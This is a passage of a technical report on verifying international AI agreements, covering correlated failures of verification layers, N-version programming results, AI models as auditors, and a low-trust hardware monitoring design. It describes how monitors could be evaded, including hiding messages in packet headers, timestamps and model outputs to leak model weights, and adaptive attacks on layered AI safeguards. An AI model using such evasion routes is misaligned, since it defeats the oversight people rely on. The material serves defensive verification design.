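The first term is the chance of a shared miss, and the second is the chance that every layer misses for its own reasons. With three independent layers and q = 10 percent, the chance that all three miss is 0.1 percent. Even a β of 1 percent doubles that to 0.2 percent, while a β of 5 percent raises it to 0.59 percent and a β of 10 percent to 1.07 percent.

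For two layers, β is close to the correlation ρ. If q and β are both 10 percent, 1.81 percent of violations get past both layers, so ρ is 0.09.

Because β is a share of q, keeping β fixed as layers improve assumes that shared failures fall in proportion, which is often wrong. Suppose better software cuts each layer's miss probability from 10 to 5 percent, but a 1 percent risk of foundry sabotage stays the same. The true β rises from 10 to 20 percent, and about 1 percent of violations still get past all three layers. An analyst who kept β at 10 percent would estimate about 0.5 percent.

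*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, avoids this problem by giving the shared cause its own probability, like the 2 percent in the earlier shared-cause table.

### Failures of two, three or more layers

The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause always defeats every layer, but real shared causes often defeat only some of them. In the attack-tree example, the analysis cluster could defeat the network tap and the power sensor but not chip attestation.

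The multiple Greek letter model, from the 1980s, adds a parameter to the beta-factor model for each layer beyond the second. With three layers, β is the chance that a cause which defeats one layer also defeats at least one other, and γ is the chance that a cause which defeats two also defeats the third. If each layer fails 10 percent of the time (q), β is 10 percent and γ is 50 percent, a single shared cause defeats all three layers 0.5 percent of the time. Combinations of failures that each defeat only one or two layers raise the total chance of all three failing to about 0.64 percent, compared with 1.07 percent in the beta-factor model.

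The alpha-factor model is easier to fit to data because its parameters come directly from counts of events. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, give the formula

α_k = n_k / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_m)

where m is the number of components in the group and n_k is the number of events in which exactly k of them failed through the same cause.

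Suppose testers record 100 failure events in a three-layer scheme. One layer fails in 95 events, two layers fail in 3, and all three fail in 2, so α₁ is 95 percent, α₂ is 3 percent and α₃ is 2 percent. These events contain 95 + 6 + 6 = 107 individual layer failures, and 6 of those, or 5.6 percent, come from events in which all three layers failed. If each layer misses 10 percent of violations, all three therefore miss 0.56 percent of violations because of a single shared cause. A shared failure of two layers that coincides with a separate failure of the third adds about 0.07 percent, and three separate failures add another 0.07 percent, for a total of about 0.7 percent.

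### Estimates from nuclear plants

Idaho National Laboratory maintains a database of shared failures for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) uses it to estimate α for pumps, valves, generators and other equipment. For a pair of components, its general starting value for α₂ is 2.05 percent, about half the value from older data. Since each shared event involves two individual failures, this corresponds to a β of about 4 percent. For a group of three, α₂ is 1.44 percent and α₃ is 0.47 percent. If three verification layers failed in this pattern and each missed 10 percent of violations, about 0.27 percent of violations would get past all three.

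Some equipment has much higher values. The highest α₂, 15.3 percent, is for extreme conditions clogging the moving screens that filter cooling water. It corresponds to a β of about 27 percent. A storm can wash debris against all of the screens even if they are in perfect order.

As plants improve, there are also fewer shared failures from which to estimate correlation. Ma and colleagues report that the number fell from 164 in 1997–2001 to 13 in 2017–2020, and they expect estimation to become harder. When a type of equipment has almost no record, the estimate stays near the starting value, which reflects other equipment. For one type of emergency pump, only five reactors had two or more, and none had recorded a shared failure, so Ma and Kvarfordt's α₂ of 2.05 percent comes mostly from the starting value. The first edition of their report gave 0.57 percent because it included reactors with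 only one such pump, which contributed about 60 separate failures but could never have had a shared one. A Verifier would make the same mistake if it tested each layer alone and counted the results as evidence of independence.

Engineers without enough data can use a checklist. The best known is in part 6 of IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. It awards points for measures such as separating cables, using different technologies and training staff, and converts the total into a β between 0.5 and 10 percent. According to Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, the standard's support made the beta-factor model the usual choice. The IEC classes the method as guidance and limits it to hardware. *UK Experience of Developing Alpha Factors for Use in Nuclear PRA Models* (Rowlands and El-Shanawany, 2014) reports that engineers normally set β for Britain's gas-cooled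 reactors with the Unified Partial Method, which also uses structured scoring.

A related checklist, *Appendix 10. Scoring Criteria for BETAPLUS Common Cause Model*, shows the kind of judgement involved. In one of its two scoring columns, two electronic channels score up to 85 points if they are on separate circuit boards and up to 95 if they are in separate rooms or buildings. An electronic channel paired with a mechanical one scores up to 100 points for diversity. These scores make sense for fires and faulty parts, but in AI verification, separate buildings would deserve few points if the Prover guarded both.

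### Digital safety systems

Software is harder to score because every copy contains the same mistakes. In its guidance, the NRC warns that a hidden design defect can disable redundant digital systems together, and counts firmware as software. A long record without failures is weak evidence against such a defect, since the conditions that trigger it may never have occurred. Zhang, Bao and colleagues write in *An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems* that existing analyses focus mainly on hardware, while most redundant designs use similar digital platforms or software.

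The regulator's 1993 policy avoids the need for the missing data by having applicants assume that the failure occurs. According to an NRC presentation, they must analyse each postulated common-mode failure for each event in the plant's safety analysis. If the failure could disable a safety function, they normally need a different means of protection that is unlikely to fail in the same way.

In *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, Dorman (2022), the NRC's top staff official, proposed letting applicants use risk calculations to justify their level of protection, even with no diverse automatic backup. Applicants could still use the old route under NRC's *Proposed Expanded Policy for Digital I&C CCFs*. The commissioners expanded the policy in NRC's *SRM-SECY-22-0076* (2023). Ma and colleagues report that Idaho National Laboratory is still exploring whether operating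 data can support estimates for digital systems.

A Verifier could use the 1993 approach without any probabilities. It would assume, for example, that the Prover controls the software in every network tap, and ask which remaining layer would detect a secret training run. If none would, the scheme needs another check.

Ma and colleagues also distinguish a defect that disables redundant digital channels from the failure of one digital system that controls many devices. Analysts should model the single controlling system explicitly instead of accounting for it with a general parameter. In AI verification, the foundry and the analysis cluster should likewise appear in the attack tree. The Verifier can then reserve β for unidentified causes, which avoids counting the foundry twice.

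### Why reactor figures do not transfer

AI verification has no comparable failure record. Operators find a pump that won't start the next time they test it, but when a verification layer misses a violation, the miss may go undetected and so never be counted.

The layers also differ from each other more than the components in a nuclear group, which are usually similar. Suppose a network tap misses 5 percent of violations and a whistleblower programme misses 50 percent. Applying a β of 10 percent to the tap gives a shared miss probability of 0.5 percent, but applying it to the whistleblower programme gives 5 percent. The second figure would mean that every violation the tap missed also escaped the whistleblowers because of a shared cause. For unlike layers, it is better to estimate the probability of the shared cause directly, as *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* does.

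The most serious difficulty is that a Prover would deliberately look for a single way past all the layers, whereas a storm that blocks every screen does so by accident. A β measured on accidents is therefore probably too low for sabotage of similar devices. It could still be too high for a tap and a whistleblower programme, which have less in common than two pumps of the same model. Reactor data cannot show which of these errors is larger.

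### Measurements on AI safeguards

Nobody appears to have published a measured correlation between layers of AI verification. Baker and colleagues call their six layers largely independent based on design analysis and interviews, but give no numerical estimate. Since 2025, researchers have studied the related problem of the safeguards that developers put around AI models. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

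In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) considered whether each of seven AI safety techniques might fail under each of seven conditions. They tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these failure conditions, with notable variation. Their analysis is theoretical, so it can suggest which techniques to combine but not how strongly the techniques' failures are correlated.

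*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) has much firmer data. Yang tested layers that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action, such as deleting a database. One layer was a list of 174 text-matching rules, and four were AI models acting as judges. Of 1,119 labelled actions, 560 should have been blocked. Two of the judges each missed 10.5 percent of these. If their misses were independent, 1.1 percent of the 560 would have got past both judges, but 5.2 percent did. The beta-factor formula gives a β of about 46 percent, far above the top of the IEC range. The rules missed 13.4 percent, and 1.3 percent got past both the rules and one of these judges, close to the 1.4 percent expected under independence.

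Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers,

n = ln(P_joint) / ln(g)

where P_joint is the observed joint miss rate and g is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. The two judges are worth ln(0.052) / ln(0.105), or about 1.3 layers. On a strict count, pairs of judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rules plus one judge were worth 1.9 to 2.1. Judges from different companies showed no clear advantage over judges from the same one.

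These results support combining different kinds of check. Yang's test detected no correlation between the rules and the judges, but that does not establish that they are independent. The actions also came from fixed collections, and nobody adapted them to get past the layers. On one collection outside the rules' intended domain, the rules missed 53 percent. An attacker who could read the rules would presumably get even more past them.

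Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, used adaptive attacks against seven safeguards around small open AI models. They distinguish three meanings of "failing together". An attacker may achieve the same harmful goal against each of two safeguards separately, using a different method each time. A single input may get past both safeguards. Or an attack may defeat the assembled system. None of these results reliably predicts the others.

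In the main test, two runs of the same attack on a model without safeguards succeeded on many of the same goals, with a correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards was clearly more correlated than that, so much of the apparent overlap between safeguards may reflect how easy each goal was to achieve. Wherever the data allowed a clear comparison, the assembled system also let through more attacks than estimates from separate tests had predicted. The most effective safeguard cut the success rate of one attack from 74 to 3 percent, but a second type of attack succeeded 19 percent of the time with a thirtieth of the effort. A correlation measured with one red team may therefore not hold for another.

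### Experts, red teams and attack costs

Until pilots produce data, structured expert judgement is the easiest substitute. Organisers can ask experts questions with known answers, then give more weight to those who judged their own uncertainty well. Experts will probably find conditional questions easier than questions about correlation. For example, organisers could ask how likely the power sensor is to miss a violation that the tap has missed. If the answers range from 20 to 60 percent and the tap misses 10 percent of violations, then between 2 and 6 percent of violations get past both layers. The organisers should report that range, because an average would hide the disagreement. Experts who have read the same few reports may also share the same mistakes.

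Red teams can provide direct evidence of correlation if they attack a complete pilot and the organisers record how many layers each team defeats. Suppose 40 teams attack three layers: 24 defeat none, ten defeat one, four defeat two and two defeat all three. The teams defeated a layer in 24 of 120 attempts, or 20 percent per layer. If the layers failed independently, 0.8 percent of teams would be expected to defeat all three, but 5 percent did. With so few teams, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 5 percent figure runs from about 0.6 to 17 percent.

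Showing that the layers rarely fail together would be even harder. If none of the 40 teams defeated all three layers, the Verifier could say with 95 percent confidence only that the joint failure rate was below 7.2 percent. Reducing that limit to 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 independent attempts with no joint failure, and the limit would still apply only to attackers like those in the test.

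The organisers must also decide how to score partial success, such as blinding a tap for an hour. The NRC database splits partial failures among several outcomes. In one example from Ma and Kvarfordt, an event that degraded three components counts as 0.81 of a single failure, 0.18 of a double failure and 0.01 of a triple failure. The organisers should set the scoring rule before the test, because it can change the conclusions. In Yang's study, five conclusions reversed depending on whether a request for human review counted as stopping the action.

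Analysts can bound the risk of joint failure even without a point estimate. If three layers each miss 10 percent of violations, all three must miss between 0 and 10 percent, whatever the correlation. Evidence about shared causes can narrow this range, but analysts have to bound the probability that all the layers fail together. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) includes a lower bound on safety that rises from 78.5 to 86 percent as the assumed rate of paired failures rises from 0.5 to 3 percent. The paper warns that the true risk rises at the same time. The bound rises because its formula adds back the overlap between failures. When more failures coincide, fewer occasions have any failure, but more have no working layer.

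When an opponent chooses the attack, the overlap in the effort needed to defeat each layer may be more informative than the overlap in failure rates. Suppose one red team needs 50 days to defeat the tap, and another needs 40 days to defeat the sensor. If the first team then defeats the sensor in ten more days, 30 fewer than the second team needed, the sensor adds ten days of protection rather than 40. Part of that 30-day difference may come from general practice, so the organisers should compare several teams that start with different layers.

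### Whether a rough estimate is better than none

The main argument for using a rough β is that multiplying the miss probabilities without one assumes β is zero. The next table applies several values of β to three layers that each miss 10 percent of violations. The nuclear and AI values come from pairs, so applying them to three layers assumes that a shared cause that defeats two layers would also defeat the third.

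| Basis for β | β | All three layers miss |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying the miss probabilities | 0% | 0.1% |
| Typical pair of components in US nuclear plants | 4% | 0.5% |
| Top of the IEC range | 10% | 1.1% |
| Cooling-water screens in extreme conditions | 27% | 2.7% |
| Two AI judges in Yang's test | 46% | 4.6% |

None of these values was measured on AI verification, and they differ by a factor of more than ten. A negotiator who saw only "1.1 percent" might take it for a measurement and accept a riskier agreement. Rival governments could argue over checklist points to get the β they wanted. NRC analysts warn that uncertain models can also overstate shared failures and affect decisions. A Verifier that set β too high might abandon a useful layer.

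The false-precision objection is convincing against using any single β to forecast whether a violation will escape detection, but it is weaker when the same choice is best across the plausible range of β. One such choice is the earlier advice to remove shared causes before adding layers. For three layers that each miss 10 percent of violations, halving β helps more than adding a fourth layer with the same weaknesses, as long as β is above about 2 percent. The Verifier can therefore make this decision without knowing whether β is 4 or 46 percent.

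## Design diversity and the evidence from N-version experiments

A Verifier that cannot measure how strongly its layers are correlated can still try to make them fail differently by building them in different ways. Engineers call this design diversity, and the best evidence on how well it works comes from software. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from the same specification. All the versions run on the same inputs, and a voter accepts the answer that most of them give. The other versions can outvote a faulty one only if they do not fail on the same inputs.

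### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reported the first rigorous test of whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities, one in Virginia and one in California, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to read simulated radar points, check 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other, and every program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a trusted program.

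The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07 percent. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, about 100 standard deviations above the expected number. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Programs written in different places also failed together. One from Virginia and one from California did so 325 times, when about two would be expected if their failures were independent.

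Some of the mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. To test whether three points were on a straight line, more than one programmer checked for an angle of 0 degrees but forgot 180.

Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming at UCLA, and several former students objected that Knight and Leveson's programs came from a casual classroom process. They said their own experiments were more disciplined and had produced very few identical faults. Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answers that counting identical faults does not test independence, because different faults can cause failures on the same input. Their programs also had lower failure rates than those in the UCLA experiments for which failure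 rates were published. A later NASA experiment with 20 programs, in which one of the critics took part, also rejected independence.

Diversity still improved reliability. The average group of three programs, with majority voting, failed on 0.004 percent of inputs, about 17 times less often than the average single program. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about 0.0001 percent. However, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

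Gains also varied in other experiments. Bishop's *Review of Software Design Diversity* (1995) puts the average gain from groups of three at a factor of 4 in the NASA experiment, although Knight and Leveson's figures for it imply about 30. In a later experiment with flight-control software, the factor was 13. None of these results would let an engineer assume independence in a new system. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption for life-critical software.

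### Why separate teams fail together

A model that Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985 explains how teams can fail together without ever communicating. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen team's program fails on input x. As in the example of two intrusion detectors, the model treats failures on any given input as independent, but some inputs are harder than others. For a random input, therefore,

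P(both fail) = (mean θ)² + Var(θ)

The variance is zero only if all inputs are equally hard, and otherwise it is positive.

Suppose that two programs each fail 1 percent of the time on 90 percent of inputs, and 50 percent of the time on the hard 10 percent. The mean failure rate is 5.9 percent, so independence would give a joint failure rate of 0.35 percent. The actual rate is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5², or 2.5 percent, about seven times as high. When one program fails, the input has an 85 percent chance of being hard, and on hard inputs the other program fails half the time. Separating the development teams more strictly would not change these figures.

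The specification is a common source of hard inputs, because every team works from it. In one German experiment that Bishop reviews, the specification caused only 12 of the 104 faults, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. Tests written from a specification tend to share its omissions. In verification, the agreement's definition of a violation serves as the specification. If it omits a new way of training models, every layer built to it may miss that method, whoever designed the layer.

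The structure of the task can also make failures coincide. Bishop's example is a program that outputs "yes" if any one of several conditions is true. An error in one condition stays hidden whenever another condition is true, so unrelated errors in two programs show up on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson's task contained many steps of this kind, and Bishop suspects that it was close to a worst case. Verification layers that report only whether a data centre exceeded a limit might behave similarly. Their measurement errors would change the answer only at sites close to the limit, which would be the same sites for every layer.

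### Forcing versions to fail on different inputs

Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to forced diversity, in which a project manager requires the teams to use different methods. Each method then has its own θ(x), and a covariance replaces the variance, as in the formula for two intrusion detectors. Unlike the variance, the covariance can be zero or negative. The next table pairs a program from the previous example with a second one that also fails 5.9 percent of the time overall.

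| How often the second program fails | Covariance | Both fail |
|---|---|---|
| 50% on the hard tenth of inputs, 1% on the rest | Positive | 2.5% |
| 5.9% on all inputs | Zero | 0.35% |
| 1% on the hard tenth, 6.4% on the rest | Negative | 0.11% |

Real examples of negative covariance are scarce. According to Littlewood and colleagues, the covariance was positive in the data from Knight and Leveson's two universities, and negative only in a rather contrived experiment with planted errors. Bishop describes two faults, one in each of two reactor protection programs, that could never produce a wrong answer at the same time because one could only turn a correct 0 into a 1 and the other could only turn a correct 1 into a 0.

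Using a different method for the second program does not help if it makes that program too unreliable. If the second program failed at random on half of all inputs, its failures would be uncorrelated with the first program's, but both programs would still fail together on 2.95 percent of inputs. With a second program built using the first method, that figure would be lower, at 2.5 percent.

The benefit of diversity also depends on how the Verifier combines the results. Under Littlewood and Miller's theory, spreading the layers as evenly as possible over the available methods is best if an alarm from any one layer triggers an investigation and the methods are about equally good. With three methods and five layers, a split of two, two and one is better than three, one and one. They found no such simple rule for systems that need two out of three votes, and diversity can even make these systems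 worse. Suppose three layers each miss 10 percent of violations, and every violation that gets past one layer also gets past exactly one other. No violation gets past all three, but a Verifier that waits for two alarms misses 15 percent, more than it would with a single layer.

### Different suppliers, designs and physical principles

Layers can differ in who supplies them, how they are designed or what they physically measure. Each kind of difference removes some shared causes of failure and leaves others:

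| What differs | Example | Shared cause removed | Shared causes that may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Certificates from two vendors' chips | Theft of one vendor's key | Design choices that both vendors made |
| Design | Two attestation methods | A flaw in one method | Reliance on the chip to describe its own work |
| Physical principle | A chip certificate and a power measurement | False reports by the chip | Foundry, data path, definition of a violation |

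Using different suppliers is the easiest form of diversity to arrange, but it is probably the weakest protection. Intel and AMD processors, for example, shared a weakness in memory encryption. A different design would have avoided that weakness, but a second attestation method still relies on data the chip reports about itself. A power meter outside the chip does not rely on that data, so it can expose some forged certificates.

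Aircraft designers use diversity when they install instruments that measure speed or altitude by different physical principles. Littlewood and colleagues call this functional diversity. It reduces the correlation between sensor failures, but they warn that it does not guarantee independence between design faults in the software that processes the readings.

A power meter cannot distinguish a forbidden job from a declared one of the same size. Pairing it with a chip certificate therefore gives redundancy against undeclared extra work, but not against a forbidden job run in place of a declared one. For redundancy against such swaps, the Verifier would need a third check that examines the content of the work, such as re-running random segments.

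### Programs written by AI

N-version programming never became common, partly because writing a program several times is expensive. AI has removed much of that cost, so a Verifier could now order dozens of versions of the software in a network tap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment to test whether such versions fail independently. They gave the original specification to 23 AI models, which used five coding tools and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the acceptance tests.

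Two or more programs failed together on 429 of one million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the programs made the same geometric mistake of calculating the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Using different programming languages often made no difference. Of the 146 cross-language pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

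Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues regard as strong evidence that the method is useful. However, a single bad program accounted for 56 percent of the failures. The other 47 programs averaged 173 failures each, so most of the gain came from outvoting that one program. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, probably because their members shared a mistake.

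Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in a larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, which tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved correctly from 88 to 91 percent, which was 44 percent of the gain expected if failures were independent. When all five programs came from the same model, the proportion was 24 percent. Asking for an unconventional solution hardly affected the correlation between failures. Failures overlapped most on extreme inputs, such as the largest allowed values, where a Prover looking for a weakness would probably start.

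### AI models as auditors

AI models might also do some of the checking, as Baker and colleagues and Cankaya propose. An AI auditor could read the Prover's confidential code or data and report only whether the Prover complied with the rules, whereas a human inspector would learn the secrets. Two governments might each want an auditor they trust, and using several models may seem to provide several independent opinions.

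*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how much evidence such agreement provides. AI judges picked the better of two answers in cases where the correct choice was known. Ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation of 0.21. By the formula used earlier for copies of one model, they were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

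More capable judges were more accurate but less independent. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Leading models from different providers were about as correlated (0.42) as three Gemini models from Google (0.40), so using different providers gave no protection against shared errors.

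The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07, so a much weaker second judge can be more useful than a strong one. Two leading models that each err 8 percent of the time, with a correlation of 0.56, make the same error in about 4.8 percent of cases. Replacing one of them with a small model that errs 34 percent of the time lowers the figure to about 3.6 percent. However, the small model would also raise many mistaken objections, which someone would have to investigate.

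Stronger models may not always fail more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* supports that pattern for multiple-choice questions, but Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models in their coding study had more distinctive failures than the weaker ones, so the Verifier would have to measure the correlation on its own task. Using another kind of AI may not prevent shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised "decision models" and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

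Majority voting works poorly when auditors share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, but at least one model was right on 98.4 percent. A Verifier could use this by sending a case to human experts whenever any auditor objects, if both sides can tolerate the extra investigations and the experts' access to the evidence.

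An auditor may also be too lenient towards models that resemble it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that a model grading others overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company. The grader marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. If the Prover's AI engineers and the Verifier's auditor came from the same model family, the auditor might overlook a flaw in the engineers' code.

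All these studies measured unintentional errors, whereas a Prover with access to the auditing models could test its violations on them beforehand. This is a reason to pair an AI auditor with a check that does not use AI, such as text-matching rules. In Yang's test, the violations those rules missed showed no detectable correlation with the ones AI judges missed.

### The costs of diversity

Every additional design is another product to secure, and the Prover bears more of this risk because a leak from any one of three monitors can expose its secrets, while the Verifier needs only one of them to detect a violation. If each design has an independent 5 percent chance of a flaw that leaks data, using three designs instead of one raises the risk of a leak from 5 to 14 percent. A Prover that is complying with the treaty could therefore still have good reasons to refuse the extra monitors.

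False alarms add up in the same way. If each monitor raises a false alarm in 1 percent of monthly checks, a Verifier with 100 sites has to investigate about one a month with one design per site and about three with three. Comparing designs creates further false alarms, because different programs can give slightly different but acceptable answers. For example, two trusted computers that re-run the same AI training may round numbers differently and produce different hashes. Designers can reduce such disagreements by requiring the versions to match at set intermediate steps, but Bishop notes that this may make the versions less diverse.

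Diversity can also interfere with the work that prevents mistakes. Airbus used different software versions in the flight controls of several aircraft, but Boeing decided against this for its 777. Keeping the software teams separate would have restricted their conversations with the engineers who wrote the requirements, and Boeing considered those conversations an important defence against errors in the requirements. Both companies did use more than one type of processor.

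Finally, several designs have to share the available reviewers. Suppose a thorough review of one design leaves a 2 percent chance that the Prover can defeat the device, but dividing the same effort among three designs leaves a 20 percent chance for each. If the flaws are independent, the Prover has a 0.8 percent chance of being able to defeat all three, so three designs are safer than one. With a β of 10 percent, the beta-factor model gives a 2.6 percent chance, and the single design is safer. The two options break even at a β of about 7 percent. These inputs are invented, but that value is well within the range of β measured in nuclear plants and AI safeguards, so neither choice is clearly better in general.

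### One simple design that everyone examines

The alternative is to build one monitor that is as simple as possible, publish the design and invite both sides and outside experts to attack it. This is most attractive for small devices. Both sides could examine every transistor of an old processor like the one Kütt and Glaser used, but nobody could do the same for three modern AI chips. A single public design also means that no state has to trust a rival's secret version, as it would if each side built its own.

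Bishop's analysis of voting shows why quality should come first. If each version has a probability p of containing no faults, and faulty versions all fail alike, a group of three has a fault-free majority with probability

p²(3 − 2p)

When each version has a 50 percent chance of being fault-free, the group is no better than one version. At 90 percent, the group cuts the risk from 10 to 2.8 percent, and at 99 percent from 1 to 0.03 percent. But at 30 percent, the group has a fault-free majority only 22 percent of the time, so a single version is more likely to be fault-free. New vulnerabilities are frequently found in confidential computing products, so they may be closer to the bottom of this range than the top. Voting among several of them would be a poor substitute for a device simple enough to get right.

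Supporters of diversity can reply that experts overlook things too, often the same ones. Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused joint failures. They suggest this is because the people who write the tests are prone to the same misconceptions as the programmers. A single design offers no protection against a flaw that all its reviewers miss, however many reviewers there are.

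Developers can get some of the benefits of both approaches by writing several versions but installing only one. They run the versions on the same inputs during testing and investigate every disagreement. In a repeat of the reactor protection experiment, this method found 31 of 33 distinct faults, according to Bishop. On Knight and Leveson's programs, it found 18 of 27, as many as more laborious methods. AI coding tools now make the extra versions cheap to produce, and because developers never install them, these versions add no equipment that could leak data or raise false alarms. The main limitation is that versions with the same mistake agree, so the test does not reveal it.

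Using a single design is also much safer within one layer than across the whole scheme, where one undiscovered flaw could defeat every layer. A Verifier could therefore choose one thoroughly examined design for each layer and require that these designs share as few components and as little code as possible.

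## Dividing layers among parties that distrust each other

Even well-separated designs can fail together if one government controls the people who build and run them. An agreement can reduce this risk by putting rivals in charge of different layers, or of different devices within a layer. If an American computer and a Chinese computer check the same records, a false result passes only if the two governments collude or someone compromises both computers. Collusion is unlikely while each government fears that the other will cheat.

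How much this helps depends on who is cheating. A Prover that breaks the rules will make its own computer confirm the false result, so that computer gives the Verifier no protection. Suppose each side has a 10 percent chance of secretly compromising the other's computer (another invented figure). The Verifier's risk is then 10 percent, not the 1 percent that multiplying would give. The Prover's computer is there to keep the Verifier's computer from leaking the Prover's secrets. To lower its risk, the Verifier needs a third computer from a party that the Prover does not control.

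### Cankaya's architecture

The most detailed design of this kind is in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a June 2026 working paper by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Each side relies on its own trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must behave correctly for that side's security to hold. Each side also distrusts every chip made abroad, even after inspecting it.

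The only parts that both sides must trust, mainly passive optical splitters, are simple enough to inspect. The simplest kind of splitter is two or more glass fibres fused together, so light entering one fibre leaves through several. A splitter has no electronics in which to hide a trojan, and either side can examine it under a microscope or take it to a laboratory at short notice.

The system works as follows:

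1. The Verifier's taps hash the traffic of a group of AI servers. They send out only the hashes, without timestamps, because the last digits of a timestamp could carry a hidden message.
2. A splitter on the outgoing fibre gives the Prover the same hashes that the Verifier receives. The Prover recalculates them from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap has sent nothing else.
3. The Prover keeps the original data and writes a manifest, which lists what each stretch of hashes represents.
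4. Later, the Verifier picks some hashes at random and sends its choice over a one-way link to a sealed auditing environment inside the Prover's data centre.
5. The Prover supplies the matching data. Splitters copy the data to at least three small clusters of computers. The Prover trusts one cluster, the Verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last.
6. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes, re-runs the declared AI work and screens it for forbidden uses.
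7. The clusters compare their verdicts. If they agree, the result leaves the environment and both sides see exactly what leaves. If they disagree, nothing leaves and the parties investigate.

Light can also carry hidden signals in its timing or wavelength. The Prover therefore converts each outgoing message to an electrical signal and retransmits it as new light at a random moment. Since the Verifier has no reason to trust this relay, another splitter returns a copy of the relayed message to the Verifier's device, which compares it with the original.

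Re-running an AI model requires powerful chips that neither side can vouch for. In Cankaya's design, a small trusted device sends the inputs to an ordinary AI server but withholds the Prover's claimed output, so a corrupted server cannot simply copy it. But the Prover supplies the inputs and might hide the expected answer in them for a trojan in the server to find. The design's other clusters would probably expose this trick if their servers came from different suppliers.

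### The gateway at the edge of the data centre

Cankaya and four colleagues specify the capture device more fully in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. Their gateway has to hash the traffic entering and leaving a data centre and stop the Prover from hiding messages in that traffic.

The sender of a network packet can fill some header fields more or less freely, and so can hide messages in them. A port number can carry about 15 hidden bits. The gateway overwrites these fields with random numbers, but whoever generates those numbers could also hide messages in them. Each side therefore commits to a secret number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two bit by bit. The result is random as long as at least one side chose its number at random.

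The Prover also has to consider what the Verifier could learn from the hashes. AI models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a typical model has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens. If each hash covered a single token in a standard format, the Verifier could hash all 200,000 and see which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could guess meaningful sequences of up to about seven tokens within a month, so they suggest sending at least ten tokens at a time or hashing larger groups of packets.

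The largest remaining leak is through the AI model's answers. If the auditors accept small differences between an original answer and its re-run, the Prover can hide about 0.1 bits in each token by choosing among the acceptable answers. In the worst case, 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to export a one-terabyte model in under three days. Re-running the model exactly would close this leak. Faked hardware failures could leak only about 1,000 bits a day.

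### What exists and what is only specified

Many of the components are ordinary products. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* notes that suppliers sell passive splitters in volume and that the German stock exchange uses taps built from FPGAs, chips that customers configure themselves. It is still unclear whether splitters would work on the much faster links between AI chips. Other researchers have built a device that removes hidden messages from packet headers at 100 gigabits per second, but they used a programmable switch, which is easier to attack than fixed circuits.

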